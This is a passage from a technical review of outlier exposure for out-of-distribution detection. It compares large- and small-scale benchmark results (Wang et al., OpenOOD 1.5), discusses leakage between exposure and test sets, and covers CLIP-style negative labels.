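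Places365 also consists of large photographs, so image size alone probably doesn't explain the failure on ImageNet-1K. The scene classifier was trained with pictures of objects as outliers, and most of its test outliers were plainly not scenes, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to tell a thousand kinds of object from other objects. The scene classifier's closest equivalent to that task is the test in the last row, where exposure had no effect.

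### A large comparison with mixed results

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang and colleagues trained networks with and without outliers and tested them at two scales, averaging results over five runs.

The small-scale tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 300K Random Images as the exposure set. Exposure raised the mean AUROC of MSP over six test sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. With six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as outliers, it raised AUROC from 91.8% to 96.3%. The exception was the same kind of test on Tiny ImageNet, where AUROC fell from 79.8% to 78.7%.

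The large-scale tests used a ResNet-50 and scored images by the maximum logit. The researchers tried two exposure sets, the scene collection Places and YFCC15M, a part of the Flickr collection YFCC. In the ImageNet-SSB tests, all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes are known and the outliers come from ImageNet-21K. The bird, car and aircraft tests divide the classes of one specialised collection into known and unknown, and the hard versions use unknown classes that resemble the known ones more closely. These are the AUROCs:

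| Test | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-SSB, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-SSB, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars, easy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Cars, hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
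| ImageNet-R | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

Training with outliers from YFCC15M did worse than ordinary training on every test, and training with outliers from Places did worse on eight of the ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure, the best method on the standard benchmarks, performs poorly on large-scale problems.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because only ImageNet-SSB tests the detection of new objects against a thousand classes. The bird, car and aircraft tests have far fewer classes and are hard because the classes look alike, and the MixOE experiments had already shown that ordinary exposure doesn't help with such subjects. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R show known objects in altered form, so a lower AUROC there is a fault only if the detector is meant to flag a change of appearance. On ImageNet-SSB, Places exposure gained 2.1 points on the easy version and 0.5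 on the hard one, but the result depends on the score. With MSP, it gained 2.0 points on the easy version and lost 1.6 on the hard one.

ImageNet-SSB is also poor for measuring small gains. In the audit by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 53.4% of the easy version's images contained a known object. A detector that separated every true outlier perfectly but treated those images like normal ones would score only 46.6% × 1 + 53.4% × 0.5 = 73.3%. All three networks scored higher, so they flagged many images with known objects. A network could gain two points by flagging more of them.

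#### Distance between the exposure set and the test outliers

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to exposure sets that don't resemble the test outliers. To measure resemblance, Wang and colleagues took each test outlier, found the K most similar images in the exposure set, and averaged the distances between their features:

distance = (1 / (K × N)) Σ_i Σ_k d(z_i, z_k)

where N is the number of test outliers, z_i is the feature list of outlier i, and z_k is that of its k-th nearest neighbour. Detection got worse as this distance grew, on small and large test sets alike. A second measure, which compares the two collections as wholes, gave the same pattern.

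They also compared a CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to YFCC15M with one exposed to 300K Random Images, and the first did no better, although YFCC15M is far larger. This is consistent with their explanation, but the two sets differ in more than their distance from the test outliers. The 300K images come from the same web searches as CIFAR-10, so their closeness to the training data could matter just as much. A cleaner experiment would keep the source fixed and vary only what the images show.

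Some of the large-scale evidence follows almost by definition. Wang and colleagues searched the training images and the exposure set together for the nearest neighbours of test images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the neighbours of texture and scene images came from the exposure set. The neighbours of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R images were often training images, as one would expect, because both datasets show ImageNet objects.

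Closeness to the test outliers can't be a strict requirement either, since natural photographs had taught a classifier of house numbers to flag emojis.

### OpenOOD's results with matched exposure sets

OpenOOD version 1.5 offers a second comparison across scales. For the CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues used an exposure set called TIN-597. They started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR's classes. For ImageNet-200, a task with 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, the exposure set was the other 800 classes (ImageNet-800). All the networks are ResNet-18s, and the AUROCs are means of three runs:

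| Training set | Exposure set | Near, MSP | Near, exposure | Far, MSP | Far, exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Outlier exposure improved detection of near outliers by seven or eight points on CIFAR but by only 1.5 on ImageNet-200, where detection of far outliers got slightly worse. On ImageNet-200's near outliers, it still beat every method that changes only the score, the best of which reached 83.7%. On far outliers, ASH reached 93.9% without training on any outliers.

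Two other methods that train on outliers did no better on ImageNet-200. MCD scored 83.6% on near and 88.9% on far outliers. UDG, which sorts unlabelled images into known classes or outliers, scored 74.3% and 82.1%, and its classification accuracy fell from 86.4% to 68.1%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K. They say that images that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find, and that no method of this kind had been shown to work there. Altering the ordinary training images has helped more clearly on this dataset. Training with AugMix raised ASH's score on near outliers from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best in their comparison.

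By November 2026, researchers were again testing outlier exposure at larger scales. Shen and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1K and also ran the smaller test with 100 known classes and 800 outlier classes. In the smaller test, classification accuracy was 77.3% with ordinary outlier exposure and 78.9% with RecOE. The comparison did not include a network trained without outliers, so it's unclear from this test whether either method improved on ordinary training.

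### Possible causes

#### Too few clean outliers

Fewer photographs are free of known objects when a classifier knows more classes. The audit found many known objects even in test sets whose makers had tried to exclude them. It found the most in Places, the source of one of the exposure sets above. An unfiltered exposure set would probably contain known objects at least as often as these test sets do.

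According to the formula for the ideal output, if 40% of the images in an exposure set looked just like the training data, confidence in a clear normal image would fall only to 83%, still far above that for an outlier. Real networks may be affected more. Experiments on CIFAR with contaminated exposure sets found lower accuracy, but none of the ImageNet studies here compares a clean exposure set with a contaminated one.

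#### Too little coverage

An exposure set can include only some of the inputs a classifier might encounter. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that for fine-grained tasks, even a carefully chosen set may not match the distinctions between the known classes. For example, to flag a T-Rex, a classifier has to learn what separates it from a triceratops, and pictures of kitchens help little with that. The distance measurements by Wang and colleagues are the most direct test of coverage, and they support it as a partial explanation.

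Coverage doesn't easily explain the ImageNet-200 result, however. ImageNet-800 has more classes than TIN-597 and comes from the same collection as the known classes, yet the gain was much smaller. The test outliers also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

#### Conflict between the two training aims

The network has to assign high confidence to images from a thousand classes and low confidence to other objects that share most of their features. A loss of ordinary accuracy would be one sign that these goals conflict, but Zhang and colleagues found almost the same small loss at both scales, 0.4 points on each CIFAR set and 0.6 on ImageNet-200.

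Outlier exposure reduces accuracy more when known objects change in appearance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that exposure to TIN-597 reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on such images by more than 10%.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure both aims with one number, outlier-aware accuracy. At each cut-off, they count an accepted image as correct if the network gives it the right class, and a rejected outlier as correct if the network would have classified it wrongly. They divide the count by the number of test images and average over all cut-offs. With MSP, ordinary training scored 0.661 and exposure to YFCC15M scored 0.623. The overall balance was therefore worse with YFCC15M, but these scores don't show whether the conflict between the aims or the choice of outliers caused the drop.

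Testing these causes separately would require matched runs: the same photographs at 64 and 224 pixels, the same resolution with 200 and 1,000 classes, and the same exposure set before and after cleaning. None of these studies reports such runs, so the failure at 224 pixels remains unexplained.

### Leakage between the exposure set and the test

A good score after outlier exposure is evidence of general detection only if the test outliers belong to classes the network didn't see in training. If it trained on pictures of T-Rex as outliers, flagging another T-Rex is ordinary classification. In the first version of OpenOOD, the exposure classes overlapped with the test classes, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, turned the test into a simple supervised problem.

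Researchers separate the exposure set from the test set in several ways. Removing the test images from the exposure set prevents the network from memorising them, but leaves other pictures of the same objects. Removing the test classes is stricter, and version 1.5 does this for its exposure, validation and test sets. However, this method depends on how well the class names reveal overlap between the sets.

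The Tiny ImageNet experiment in the outlier exposure paper shows how hard it is to keep training outliers distinct from test outliers. One test set came from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside Tiny ImageNet, and the exposure set was ImageNet-22K with the ImageNet-1K images removed. Exposure reduced FPR95 on this test from 67.3% to 11.6%. But ImageNet-22K still contains close relatives of the removed classes, so a network could have trained on king vultures as outliers before being tested on vultures. This overlap can't explain the whole gain, because FPR95 fell even further, to 0.4%, on scenes from other collections.

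The problem is worse for ImageNet-O, because its images come from that pool. To use the pool for outlier exposure, one would have to remove every class that appears in ImageNet-O, closely related classes, and pictures that show any of those objects in the background.

Objects from the exposure classes can appear in the background of test images even when the class lists don't overlap. SSB-hard, one of ImageNet-200's near test sets, officially contains no ImageNet-1K classes, but the audit found ImageNet-1K objects in 41.6% of its images. If those objects are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, about a third of SSB-hard images contain an object from the 800 exposure classes. Outlier exposure had trained the ImageNet-200 network to give uncertain predictions on those objects, but the network still gained only 1.5 points on the near group.

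#### Recognising the source

Test outliers may come from the same source as the exposure set even when they show entirely new objects. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both consist of ImageNet pictures, while the CIFAR images came from other web searches. A CIFAR classifier could learn to give low confidence to shrunken ImageNet pictures in general, and would then do well on Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet.

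That near score of 88.3% is an average over Tiny ImageNet, which shares its source with the exposure set, and CIFAR-10, which shares its source with the training data. A network that flagged Tiny ImageNet perfectly would need only 76.6% on CIFAR-10 to reach that average, so it can't show how much the network learned about new objects. Reporting the two sets separately would help, because a gain on CIFAR-10 can't come from recognising the exposure set's source.

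On ImageNet-200, the training images and exposure set both come from ImageNet-1K, so their source does little to help a detector separate them during training. The gain from outlier exposure was also smallest on this task. This suggests that recognizing the source of images contributes to the CIFAR results, though the two tasks also differ in resolution, classes and test sets.

### Outliers given as text

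Vision-language models such as CLIP compare a picture with the names of the known classes, so outlier exposure can use words instead of images as outliers.

*ClusterMine* distinguishes two ways of adding outliers to a model like CLIP. Negative labels are extra class names that the detector uses at test time, without further training. Negative prompts are numerical representations of text, trained to capture what the known classes are not. CLIPN trains a separate text encoder for them, whereas NegPrompt uses CLIP's own.

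With negative labels, a typical score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known names:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(100 s_i) / [ Σ_known exp(100 s_i) + Σ_extra exp(100 s_j) ]

where s is the similarity between the picture and a name. Suppose a picture of a T-Rex has a similarity of 0.28 with "triceratops" and 0.24 with "crocodile", both known classes. Without extra names, triceratops gets 98% of the total. If the list also contains "T-Rex", with a similarity of 0.31, the known names together get only 5%, and the detector flags the picture.

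This method resembles a reject class more than the uniform target of ordinary outlier exposure. It doesn't change the network's weights, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that fine-tuning can cause. It also makes a wide range of outliers easy to supply, since a dictionary covers far more objects than any photo collection a research group could check by hand.

Names that overlap with known classes can also contaminate the extra list. If "police dog" is on the list, a photograph of a German shepherd might have a similarity of 0.31 with its own class and 0.30 with "police dog". The known share is then 73% instead of nearly 100%, so a strict cut-off would reject a normal image. Removing every name close to a known class prevents these false alarms but also removes the names needed to detect near outliers.

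The 2025 results on ImageNet-X and the 2026 results on ImageNet-O reflect this trade-off. General word lists helped little or not at all. NegPrompt's learned prompts did clearly better on ImageNet-X, as did the outliers' correct names on ImageNet-O. Researchers are still studying how to choose the words. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) is devoted to this question and cites earlier work that uses large language models to suggest possible outliers.

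Leakage is possible with text too, since a word list can include the names of the test outliers. It is legitimate to use a general dictionary, since anyone can do the same in practice, but not to choose or adjust the list after seeing the test classes. Readers can't tell from the published score alone which was done.

### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

If a classifier is trained only on CIFAR-10, objects outside the ten classes are probably also absent from its training data. CLIP, however, was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, which very likely included T-Rexes identified by name. A T-Rex is an outlier for CLIP only because the user's list of classes doesn't include one.

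The formal definition of the task reflects this change. In *NegRefine*, an image is in-distribution if it belongs to one of the listed classes, regardless of what the model was trained on. Lu and colleagues likewise note that the definition of OOD is evolving with large pretrained models. They treat detectors based on these models as a separate category, divided by whether the user supplies no examples, a few examples or a full training set.

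The new definition is adequate for many uses. A wildlife camera that sorts ten species and passes everything else to an expert must detect anything outside those ten, and a model that recognises other species has an advantage. The tests of pretrained models mostly measure this ability. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-1K, CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier on far outliers but had no clear advantage on near ones. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, was better on both.

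Those results are weaker evidence about objects missing from the model's training data, such as a product designed after the data was collected or a rare disease with few published images. A model that has learned to recognize an object can reject it by naming it correctly, but to reject a new object it must detect that no known name fits. Textual outliers help with new objects only if some word on the list is a closer match than every known class.

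Testing this would require outliers that are demonstrably absent from the training data. If the training data is public, researchers could search it for copies of the test images and for captions that name the test objects. Otherwise, they could photograph objects that did not exist when the data was gathered. Removing ImageNet-21K's labels from training isn't sufficient, because the model can still train on the same photographs from web pages.
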